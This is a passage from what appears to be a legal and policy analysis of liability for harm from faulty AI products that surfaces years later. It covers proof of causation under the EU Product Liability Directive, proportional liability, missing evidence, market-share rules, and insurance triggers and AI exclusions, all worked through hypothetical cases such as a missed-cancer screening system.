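A letter can also start the victim's limitation period. Suppose the hospital had written to the patient in June 2029 to explain that the software had missed visible tumours, name the provider and offer a new examination. If doctors had found her cancer in July, she would have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive would then have ended in July 2032, rather than in early 2036 as in the original story. She would have had to sue earlier, but doctors would have treated the cancer more than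 three years sooner, so she would still be far better off.

The risk is greater for a woman who never opens the letter. The provider may argue that she should have known from 2029, and she may not think of suing until she becomes ill years later. A woman whose examination finds nothing has a better answer, because she has no known damage and her three years should not have started. To avoid such disputes, the letter should say plainly that a time limit may apply and where to get free advice. The register should show whether the letter arrived. A regulator could also press the provider to agree not to count any time before the re-examinations are finished.

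## Proving cause when evidence is missing or only statistical

A woman may learn from a letter about a faulty AI system that she has a claim, but she still has to prove it. Suppose the start-up that supplied the patient's screening system had survived and she could sue it in 2033. Even with a solvent defendant and enough time to sue, she might lose for lack of evidence.

### What a claimant has to prove

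Article 10(1) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires a claimant to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. In a negligence claim, she must instead prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a case in which a developer releases a model without enough safety testing and the model gives someone advice that injures him. He must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would have held the model back.

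Delay makes cause harder to prove, but it can strengthen other parts of the patient's case. Her damage is clearer in 2033 than it would have been in 2028, because doctors now know that the cancer has spread. Evidence of a defect may improve too, since the cancer registry has had six years to collect results. But the radiologist has read tens of thousands of scans since hers and can't remember whether the software marked anything on it. People whose harm surfaces late may therefore have better evidence about the whole group than about themselves.

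A defect in an AI system is also harder to define than a crack in a bottle. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University points out that AI products exhibit "behavior" rather than a fixed condition. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but none for products. A screening system that misses some tumours may be as good as anyone could expect, so a patient claiming a defect needs a comparison, such as the rate at which radiologists working without it miss tumours.

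To prove cause, the pensioner must show that he would have kept his pension if the AI adviser had explained the guarantee, and after twenty years his only evidence is his own word. American courts often help people in his position with a "heeding presumption", which Ramakrishnan describes in cases about missing warnings. The court assumes that the person would have followed a proper warning unless the defendant shows otherwise.

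### Disclosure and presumptions under the Directive

Article 9 lets the patient ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. She first needs enough facts to make her claim plausible. The specialist's reading of the old images and proof that the hospital used the system in March 2027 should be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also make the provider present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of log files. The provider can request evidence from her in return, such as her medical file. But Article 9 applies only to the parties, so she needs national rules to get records from a hospital that she isn't suing.

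Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. The provider can rebut each presumption.

| Article | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes | Use to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Good, if the provider still has the evidence |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Good, if the provider skipped a required test |
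| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Poor, because a wrong "normal" looks just like a correct one |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Cause | Good, but open to a statistical rebuttal |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, cause or both | Depends on the meaning of "likely" |

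The homeowner has a stronger case, because a burner that stays on in a warm house is an obvious malfunction and fire is a typical result. His main difficulty is that the fire may have destroyed the controller.

The presumption in Article 10(4) seems designed for AI. The Directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the system works. But she must still show that the defect or the causal link is "likely". If that means more likely than not, the presumption adds almost nothing in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on that basis. It would help more in Germany, where judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true.

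### When the defendant has deleted the evidence

The presumption for failing to disclose has a serious gap because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Suppose the provider ran the screening system on its own servers and deleted the logs after six months, the minimum that the AI Act will set. In 2033 it has nothing to disclose, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it has not failed to disclose. By deleting its logs early, a provider avoids the presumption as well as the risk of having to hand over a damaging score.

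The patient could reply that, according to the recitals, a product counts as breaking the safety rules if it lacks logging equipment that the law requires. That covers a system that never kept logs, but probably not one whose logs somebody later deleted. She could also argue that keeping logs for only six months was unlawful for cancer screening, because the AI Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose. A court would then have to decide whether a rule about keeping logs is a safety rule meant to prevent missed cancers. Her best argument may be that the missing logs make proof excessively difficult under Article 10(4), which mentions technical complexity as only one example of what can cause such difficulty. But she would still need to show that the defect and the causal link were likely.

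Older rules on destroying evidence mostly leave the same gap, because they start to apply only when somebody expects a lawsuit.

| Rule | When the duty to keep evidence begins | Consequence of losing it | Does it reach a routine deletion in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule 37(e), on electronic evidence | When the party should expect a lawsuit | Steps to make up for the loss; the harshest sanctions only if the party meant to deprive its opponent | No |
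| English rules on disclosure | When the parties contemplate a lawsuit | The court may assume the worst, or end the case if a fair trial is impossible | No |
| *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), England | When some other law required the evidence | The court views the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically | Only if the law required the logs for longer |
| German Civil Code, section 630h, on patient records | At treatment, lasting ten years after it ends | The court presumes that the doctor didn't take the unrecorded step | Yes for the patient's file, but not for a provider's logs |

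*Keefe* involved another latent injury, a seaman's hearing loss. His employer had a duty to measure the noise on its ships but never did. The Court of Appeal held that an employer whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain must accept the risk of findings against it. The German rule applies the same idea to medical files, whether or not anyone foresaw a lawsuit.

Legislators could extend this to AI by requiring providers and deployers to keep decision records until the last possible claim expires, and by attaching a presumption to any missing record. The presumption should cover only what the record would have shown. If the patient's score is missing, the court would assume that the system failed to flag her tumour, but not that the whole product was defective. A company could rebut this by showing that it lost the record despite proper backups, or deleted it at the patient's request.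 The rule favours claimants, but a careful company can avoid the presumption at little cost because decision records take up little space.

A presumption about missing records won't help if a company avoids creating evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating their own products, because a study that finds a risk helps to prove cause and may expose the company to punitive damages. The requirement to prove cause can even favor releasing a model for download, which is riskier, because victims will struggle to prove that an attacker used a downloaded copy, whereas the developer's logs may record an attack that used a model on its servers. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly, which for a cancer-screening system would mean having someone other than the provider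 count the missed cancers.

The Law Commission notes that the few reported cases under Britain's Consumer Protection Act suggest that defect and cause are hard to prove, particularly in complex technical cases. It provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* (2025) had predicted that the review might well move towards a more claimant-friendly regime, like the EU's.

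A presumption of defect alone would not help the patient much, because cause is harder for her to prove. Risk-sharing could help her if it allows a court to divide a loss whose cause remains uncertain. Much would then depend on how the court interprets "exceptional", because nearly every claim over a missed cancer has the same difficulty, and a judge might conclude that such a common problem can't be exceptional.

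### A one-in-five chance that the AI was responsible

In the invented programme, radiologists missed 2,500 cancers with the AI and would have missed 2,000 without it. The relative risk (RR) is the rate with the AI divided by the rate without it, or 2.5 / 2.0 = 1.25. The chance that the AI caused a particular missed cancer, called the probability of causation, follows from it:

**probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%**

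The AI caused 500 of the 2,500 missed cancers, so the chance that it caused any one woman's is 20 percent. If each woman has to prove that the AI more likely than not caused her missed cancer, they all lose, including the 500 it harmed. Statistics alone meet that test only when the relative risk exceeds 2. An American appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a morning-sickness drug, by requiring evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

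Suppose a missed cancer costs a woman €100,000 on average. Under proportional liability, the provider would pay every woman 20% of her loss. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical, much worse system that causes 3,000 extra missed cancers.

| | RR of 1.25: 2,500 missed, 500 because of the AI | RR of 2.5: 5,000 missed, 3,000 because of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that the AI caused | €50 million | €300 million |
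| Provider pays under the more-likely-than-not rule | Nothing | €500 million |
| Provider pays under proportional liability | €50 million, or €20,000 per woman | €300 million, or €60,000 per woman |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the first provider pays nothing and the second pays for 2,000 cancers it had nothing to do with. Proportional liability makes each provider pay the right total, which gives providers a better incentive to reduce errors. It is less fair between the women, because those the AI harmed get a fifth of their loss and 2,000 others get money for a harm it did not cause. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this kind of compromise in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006), where a smoker who had worked with asbestos died of lung cancer. Experts put the chance that asbestos was responsible at 55%, and his employer had to pay 55% of the damages.

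The Directive does not mention proportional liability, but Article 10(3) could lead to an even larger payment. A missed cancer is typical damage from a system that makes radiologists miss cancers, so once the patient proves the defect, the court should presume that it caused her harm. Another 2,499 women could rely on the same presumption. The provider would use the study that proved the defect to answer that in 80% of cases the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway. If the court accepts this as a rebuttal, the provider pays nobody. If the court insists on evidence about each woman, the provider may have to pay all 2,500 in full, which is five times the harm it did. Neither result is attractive, and no court has ruled on this yet.

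A similar difficulty affects an American rule that Ramakrishnan discusses. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman took an excessive dose of a prescribed drug and died of a rare lung disease. The court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The rule helps claimants most when nobody has measured the risk. A patient whose own expert puts the chance at 20% would find it harder to persuade a jury to infer more.

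Individual evidence can change the 20% estimate. Suppose specialists re-read the missed cancers from clinics with and without AI, without knowing which was which, and find that 800 of the 2,500 tumours missed with the AI were plainly visible, compared with 350 of the 2,000 missed without it. For a woman with a plainly visible tumour, the chance that the AI was responsible is 450 / 800, or 56%, so she wins even under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule. For each of the other 1,700 women, it is 50 / 1,700, or about 3%. Decision records and a rerun of the old model could refine these estimates further, so courts should treat the 20% as a starting point for anyone whose records survive.

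### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on a fair comparison. If the clinics with AI also had older X-ray machines, some of the 500 extra cases are due to the machines. The result also has a margin of error. With the minimum group size of about 141,000 women, a result of exactly 1.25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.07 to 1.46, so the probability of causation could be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

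The formula also assumes that the AI never helped radiologists find a tumour they would otherwise have missed, which is unlikely. For the same net increase in misses, the more the AI prevented, the more it must have caused, and the stronger each woman's claim. Suppose it prevented 300. It must then have caused 800 to leave a net increase of 500, so the chance that it caused a given miss is 800 / 2,500, or 32%. If it prevented more than 750, that chance passes 50% and all 2,500 women could win in full.

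If the comparison is sound, the 20% is therefore a minimum, and counting missed cancers can't show how much higher the true figure is. For payments based purely on statistics, it seems sensible to use the net increase. Otherwise, large sums could be owed for a system that misses fewer cancers overall than radiologists do, because it misses some that they would have caught. A woman who can prove from her own records that the AI caused the error should still receive full compensation, because its benefit to other patients doesn't make up for her loss.

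Finally, the 20% concerns only the missed diagnosis, and the patient also has to show how much the delay harmed her. Suppose treatment in 2027 would have given her an 85% chance of surviving ten years, and treatment in 2032 gives her 25%. The delay lowered her chance by 60 percentage points. If a court discounted for both uncertainties, she would receive 20% × 60%, or 12%, of the value of a full cure.

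Courts disagree about whether to compensate people for such a loss of chance. French courts do, in proportion to the chance lost. In England, the House of Lords refused by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He got nothing for this because he would probably not have been cured anyway. By contrast, the patient can show that early treatment would probably have worked for her, but not that the AI was probably the reason she didn't get it. Compensation for lost chances favours people who were already seriously ill, and it suits medical AI well because much of that software is meant to catch disease early.

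### When nobody knows whose product it was

Sometimes a claimant can prove that a type of product harmed her but not which company made it. The daughters harmed by DES were often in this position, because about 200 companies had sold the drug. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company was liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills in question. Ramakrishnan treats *Sindell* as the best-known example of courts relaxing the rules of proof when those rules would exclude a whole category of deserving claimants.

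Dividing liability by market share made sense for DES because the companies used the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. AI models differ much more. Suppose three companies supply the screening programme, and the hospital has lost the record of whose system read the patient's scan.

| Provider | Share of the million scans | Extra missed cancers per 1,000 scans | Extra missed cancers | Share of the harm |
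|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 | 50 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 150 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 1.5 | 300 | 60% |

If the companies paid by market share, company A would pay for half the harm after causing a tenth of it, and company C would pay for a fifth after causing most of it. A court should divide the damages by each company's share of the harm, which requires error rates for each version. Without those rates, dividing by market share would favour the makers of the worst systems, and differences in hospitals' warning thresholds would distort the result further.

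Dormant defects fit *Sindell* better. If the fire had destroyed the homeowner's controller and he couldn't remember the brand, it would be reasonable to divide the cost by market share among the six manufacturers that used the faulty library, because they all sold the same defect. Any company whose own software rejected impossible temperatures would be excluded. If he remembers the shop, the Directive may give him an easier route. Under Article 8(3), when a buyer can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, the shop is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the buyer's request.

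English law took a different approach to asbestos because science could not show which of a worker's employers had caused his mesothelioma. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased his risk of the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so victims could not recover the shares of employers that no longer existed. Within three months, Parliament reversed this rule for mesothelioma, allowing a victim to recover full damages from any one liable employer. The choice between the two rules matters more as companies disappear, because it determines whether victims or the remaining solvent defendants bear the missing shares.

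The increase in risk can be quite small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied *Fairchild* to a woman whose exposure at work had raised her risk by 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The patient's 25% would qualify easily if courts extended the rule to missed cancers, but they probably won't. They have largely confined it to cases where every possible cause works in the same way, as asbestos fibres do. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords refused to infer that a medical error had caused a premature baby to lose his sight, because the error was only one of several quite different possible causes. A cancer that could have been missed because of software, a tired radiologist or a blurred image looks more like *Wilsher*. The *Fairchild* rule might fit someone who took the same bad advice from three chatbots over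 ten years, though a court would first have to accept that the three models were the same kind of cause.

### Group actions

A statistical claim is usually too expensive for one person to bring. If the study of missed cancers costs €2 million, no patient would pay for it to recover €20,000, but the cost is only 4% of the €50 million that all 2,500 women could claim together. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) makes a similar point about defective products in general, where each claim is relatively small but it may take detailed statistical analysis to establish the risk and whether there is a real problem at all.

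Article 5 of the Directive lets others claim on behalf of injured people where EU or national law allows it. The EU's separate Representative Actions Directive requires every member state to have at least one way to bring collective consumer claims, although Squire Patton Boggs' *Law Commission considering a new consumer class actions regime* notes that countries have implemented it differently. The Law Commission is considering whether to introduce consumer class actions in England and Wales, and took initial responses until 30 October 2026.

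Group actions let claimants share the cost of proof, but they don't change what the claimants must prove. If the law requires every woman to show that the AI was probably responsible, combining 2,500 claims doesn't help when the chance that it was responsible is only 20% in each. Group actions could work very well with proportional liability, because a court could set the total damages from the statistics and divide them without holding 2,500 trials. The organisers would also need a list of everyone whose scan the system read.

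### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A claimant who proves defect, damage and cause can still lose under Article 11(1)(e), which provides a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is objective, so the provider can't rely on its own ignorance if the most advanced knowledge then available would have revealed the defect.

The provider's continuing control over a model narrows this defence. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. The recitals mention only the period of control, though a provider might argue that the "or" lets it choose the earlier date. Under Article 4(5), the ability to supply updates is enough for control, so software on a hospital's own computers can remain within the provider's control for years. If researchers find a way to detect the fault in 2030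 and the provider can still update the model in 2031, the provider can't claim that the defect was undiscoverable.

This protection lasts only as long as the control does, and providers often retire models quickly. Suppose the screening provider withdrew its 2027 model in June 2028 and cut off all updates. Many of the missed tumours had not surfaced by then, so the provider could argue that nobody could have counted them. That argument should fail, because the test under the Directive is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even before the victims appeared. In 2027 the provider could have tested the system on old scans from women whose later cancers were known, or run a trial in which some radiologists worked without it. The defence is more convincing where the harm depends on something nobody yet knew how to test, such as a slow loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. It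 is hopeless in the homeowner's case, because the sensor's manual explained the fault signal on page 31.

Under Article 18, member states that already exclude the defence can keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, have long excluded it for all products. Other states can exclude it for specific categories if this serves the public interest and is proportionate, but they must notify the Commission and normally wait six months while it decides whether to issue an opinion. AI that screens for slow-developing diseases would be a good candidate, because its providers choose how much to test and patients have no way to check.

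### The dispute over new AI liability rules

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances courts would also have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

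On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, though Stanciuc notes that parts of it are not yet in force. Jahangir reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents.

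Kokalari and Virkkunen may be right that the AI Act can prevent many harms, but it gives injured people no right to compensation and no help in proving cause. The withdrawn proposal would have done less for late-surfacing harm than its supporters suggest. The pensioner could have benefited if his national law allowed the claim. The patient might not have, because the proposal's recitals excluded cases where a person makes the decision and the AI only supplies information or advice. Even if it had covered her, its presumption applied only to the link between the company's fault and the AI's output, so she would still have had to prove that the output, rather than the radiologist's mistake, led to her harm.

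American scholars disagree about how much AI changes the problem. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, partly because victims of an opaque model will struggle to show that better testing would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts regularly relax the rules of proof, especially when the defendant was clearly careless, and that they don't need to see inside a model any more than inside a human mind. They can look at the company's policies and accident rates instead. Abraham and Sharkey similarly think that existing rules can handle most cases of opacity, because many of those rules depend on outcomes and on whether the defendant acted reasonably rather than on how the AI reached its answer.

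The patient's 20% comes from not knowing what the radiologist would have seen without the screening model. Engineers could not tell her that even if they could explain every calculation in the model, so these replies, though persuasive about opacity, don't solve her problem. Strict liability wouldn't help her either, since she would still have to prove cause. Good records would settle some of these cases, and proportional liability would give the remaining women some compensation. A legislature that revives the AI Liability Directive should therefore add a rule on proportional damages, which the original proposal lacked.

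## Arranging insurance that still pays when the claim arrives

A patient who proves that a faulty AI system harmed her still has to collect compensation. Under proportional liability, the screening provider would owe €50 million for one year's missed cancers, which few start-ups could pay from their own funds. The victims would depend on the provider having insurance that covers claims made six years after the scan.

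### Two kinds of liability policy

An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during the policy period, no matter when the victim makes a claim. A company that bought one for 2027 can still use it for a 2027 injury if the claim arrives in 2033 or 2050, even if it has bought no insurance since. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during the policy period, so a company that receives a claim in 2033 needs a policy in force in 2033.

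Most claims-made policies also have a retroactive date and exclude anything the company did before it. If a provider changes insurers in 2030 and accepts a retroactive date of 1 January 2030, it loses cover for every earlier scan. An extended reporting period, or tail, gives the company extra time to report claims after a policy ends, but only for events that happened before it ended. The standard American claims-made policy for general liability includes a short tail. The company can also buy a tail with no time limit, for at most twice the annual premium, if it asks within 60 days. Run-off cover does much the same for a business that has closed, usually for a fixed number of years.

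### A scan in 2027, an exclusion in 2029 and a claim in 2033

Suppose the start-up survived and renewed its insurance every January. At the 2029 renewal, its insurer added an exclusion for all harm from AI. The patient, who was scanned in March 2027, claims in 2033.

| Policy year | If the policies are occurrence | If the policies are claims-made |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 and 2028, no exclusion | Should pay if her injury happened in that year | Ended before she claimed, so they pay only if the provider bought a tail or gave early notice |
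| 2029 to 2032, with the exclusion | Do not pay | Do not pay |
| 2033, with the exclusion | Does not pay | She claims in time, but the exclusion applies |

An exclusion added in 2029 removes cover for a 2027 scan under claims-made policies but not under occurrence policies. A provider with claims-made policies would have paid premiums in the two years when hardly any patients knew enough to claim, then lost its cover before most of them could. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* adds that a new exclusion may strengthen a claim on an older occurrence policy, because courts sometimes infer that an insurer that needed an exclusion in 2026 had been covering the risk before. The article is written for companies that buy insurance, and insurers would reply that the exclusion only clarified what the older policy already meant.

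Giving the early notice in the table can preserve a claims-made buyer's cover. Many such policies let a company report circumstances that may lead to claims, and then treat any later claim arising from them as if the victim had made it in the year of the report. If the provider had found in 2028 that its model missed visible tumours, it could have told its insurer before the exclusion took effect. This gives companies some reason to investigate their own products, which the threat of lawsuits otherwise discourages.

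An occurrence policy can still leave losses uncovered. The homeowner's fire happened in 2032, so the 2032 policy applies, with its AI exclusion, even though the faulty code dates from 2027. The pensioner's loss is purely financial, which general liability insurance doesn't normally cover. Professional liability insurance does, but it is usually claims-made, so his 2047 claim would be covered only if the pension company had a policy in force that year with no AI exclusion and a retroactive date no later than 2027.

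### When a slow injury happens

The provider's 2027 occurrence policy pays only if the patient was injured in 2027. Lawyers call the event that must fall within the policy period the trigger of coverage. Simpson Thacher, an American law firm, points out that a triggered policy may still not pay, because its other terms may rule out payment. In the asbestos cases of the 1980s, American federal appeals courts found different triggers in almost identical policy wording.

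In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the insurers who covered a manufacturer during the years when workers were exposed to asbestos had to pay. Doctors had testified that tissue damage starts soon after a worker first inhales the fibres. The court also worried that cover would be illusory if it depended on when the disease appeared, because by then a manufacturer would probably be unable to buy insurance.

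In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), the First Circuit chose manifestation as the trigger for coverage. One expert had testified that over 90% of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos, and the court thought nobody would call this an injury until it caused symptoms or a doctor could diagnose a disease. But it was hard to say when a disease had become diagnosable. In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1987), the same court accepted a rule of thumb that put this date six years before the actual diagnosis. Evidence suggested that the rule would be accurate in only about 6% of cases, but reviewing more than 25,000 claims one by one would have cost too much. The insurer could still challenge the date in a particular case with clear medical evidence.

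A third answer, injury in fact, comes from the Second Circuit's *American Home Products Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1984), which concerned 54 lawsuits over six drugs, including DES. The trial judge had required an injury that a doctor could have diagnosed during the policy period. The appeals court dropped that requirement, so a real injury during that period counts even if experts can establish it only later.

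The broadest rule is the continuous trigger, which the D.C. Circuit adopted in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene had made insulation containing asbestos and faced over 6,000 lawsuits. The court held that a policy was triggered if it was in force when the victim inhaled the fibres, while the disease developed undetected, or when it appeared. Keene could choose any triggered policy, and that insurer had to pay in full up to the policy's limits but could then seek contributions from the others. Keene couldn't combine the limits of several policies for one victim.

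These rules need some adjustment for a missed cancer, because the patient's injury is the harm that treatment in 2027 would have prevented, not the tumour itself, which the screening system didn't cause. The table assumes occurrence policies.

| Trigger | When her injury happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | March 2027, when the clinic wrongly cleared her | The 2027 policy pays |
| Manifestation | 2027, if it is enough that a doctor could have diagnosed the tumour; November 2032, if the court waits for the lump | The 2027 policy pays, or nothing does |
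| Injury in fact | When the delay first made her worse, perhaps late 2027, or 2030 if experts count only the spread of the cancer | The 2027 policy pays, or nothing does |
| Continuous | Throughout the period from March 2027 to November 2032 | The provider chooses the 2027 or 2028 policy |

The First Circuit's six-year rule would not work well here, because counting back six years from November 2032 gives November 2026, four months before the scan. Experts could date the injury more accurately by comparing the size of the tumour in the 2027 and 2032 images, which is another reason for the hospital to keep them. English courts may favour injury in fact. In *Bolton v Municipal Mutual* (2006), a mesothelioma case about public liability insurance, the Court of Appeal dated the injury to the growth of the tumour, years after the victim had inhaled the fibres.

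The reasoning in *Keene* seems particularly relevant to AI exclusions. By about 1976 the danger of asbestos was widely known, and insurers stopped selling policies that adequately covered it. If only the appearance of disease had triggered coverage, they would have escaped most of the claims from people already exposed. The D.C. Circuit decided that insurers could not use what they had learned to shift a risk they had covered back to Keene. However, the argument helps only a company with older occurrence policies, because a claims-made insurer never promised to cover claims from later years.

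Even under a continuous trigger, insurers may not pay the full amount. One judge in *Keene* would have made the company bear a share for the years when it had no insurance. If a court divided the patient's loss equally over the six years from 2027 to 2032 and treated the years with the exclusion as uninsured, the insurers would pay only a third.

### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

Cases like these help explain why insurers moved slow-developing risks to claims-made policies. An insurer that set its price in 1965 might have to pay damages at 1985 levels for a disease it hadn't known about. American malpractice insurers began moving doctors to claims-made policies in the mid-1970s, and in 1986 the industry added a claims-made version of its standard general liability policy.

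With an occurrence policy, the insurer must also hold reserves for injuries that have happened but that nobody has reported. A simple estimate is

**expected total = claims so far / share of claims normally reported by now**

Suppose victims of the 2027 screening error have claimed €2.5 million by the end of 2028. If 5% of such claims normally arrive by then, the insurer should expect a total of €50 million. If the true share is 10%, the total is €25 million, and if it is 2.5%, €100 million. Malpractice insurers can estimate the share from decades of old claims, but an AI insurer has to guess. A claims-made insurer avoids most of this uncertainty because by the end of each year it knows about nearly all the claims it will have to pay under that year's policy, and it can raise its price or add an exclusion for the following year. The uncertainty then falls on the company, and on the victim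 if the company no longer exists.

AI can also cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass an entire faulty batch, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Consider an insurer with 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million loss. The average cost is €10 million a year. If the clinics' errors are independent, losses will exceed €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clinics use the same model and fail together, the average is unchanged, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. It would need far more capital to survive that year, and it may not know which clinics share a model. Insurers could reasonably ask for the exact model version, which a good decision record already contains.

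The provider has a related problem with its policy limits. Suppose its policy pays up to €5 million per occurrence, after the provider pays the first €25,000 of each. If the model's fault counts as one occurrence, the insurer pays €5 million towards the €50 million. If each of the 2,500 missed cancers is a separate occurrence, the insurer pays nothing, because each claim is for €20,000, which is less than the €25,000 the provider must pay first. A batch clause, which treats all claims from the same defect as one, would prevent the claims from being split this way, but the provider would still need a much higher limit.

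### The exclusions and policies on sale in 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has a broader exclusion.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising out of generative AI |
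| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims arising out of any use, deployment or development of AI |

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". The coding assistant that wrote the homeowner's sensor library clearly qualifies. A mammogram reader that gives a score of 58 is less obviously generative, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers predictions, recommendations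 or decisions from its input, so it would include both the mammogram reader and the pension adviser.

The words "arising out of" in an AI exclusion may matter as much as the definition. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job. Policyholders' lawyers have good replies. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and Policyholder Pulse argues that they should not let an exclusion eliminate the cover a company paid for, which could happen if nearly every business task involves some AI. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that no leading case had yet tested the new wording.

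These exclusions also discourage companies from recording which code an AI wrote. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the maker of the sensor library kept a trace showing that an AI assistant wrote the faulty lines, its insurer could use the trace to refuse payment. If the maker deleted the trace, the insurer might have to pay. Regulators who want companies to label AI-written code should therefore be wary of exclusions that depend on who wrote it. An exclusion for untested code would make more sense, because it would give companies a reason to test their code rather than hide who wrote it.

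Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 in force. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how often the insurer uses it. The Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

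In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI, which leaves room for disputes when claims arrive. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked theirs. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

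Munich Re and Armilla now sell insurance specifically for AI, and Testudo, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. It covers financial loss, bodily injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property infringement and data leaks. But Testudo's plan excluded AI developers and companies that adapt a foundation model into their own product, so the screening start-up probably couldn't have bought it. The policy is also claims-made. Independent Agent describes the covered risks but gives no limits, retroactive date or tail, which would decide a claim in 2033. If a hospital bought such a policy in 2029 to replace its lost cover, and the retroactive date were also 2029, its 2027 scans would not be covered.

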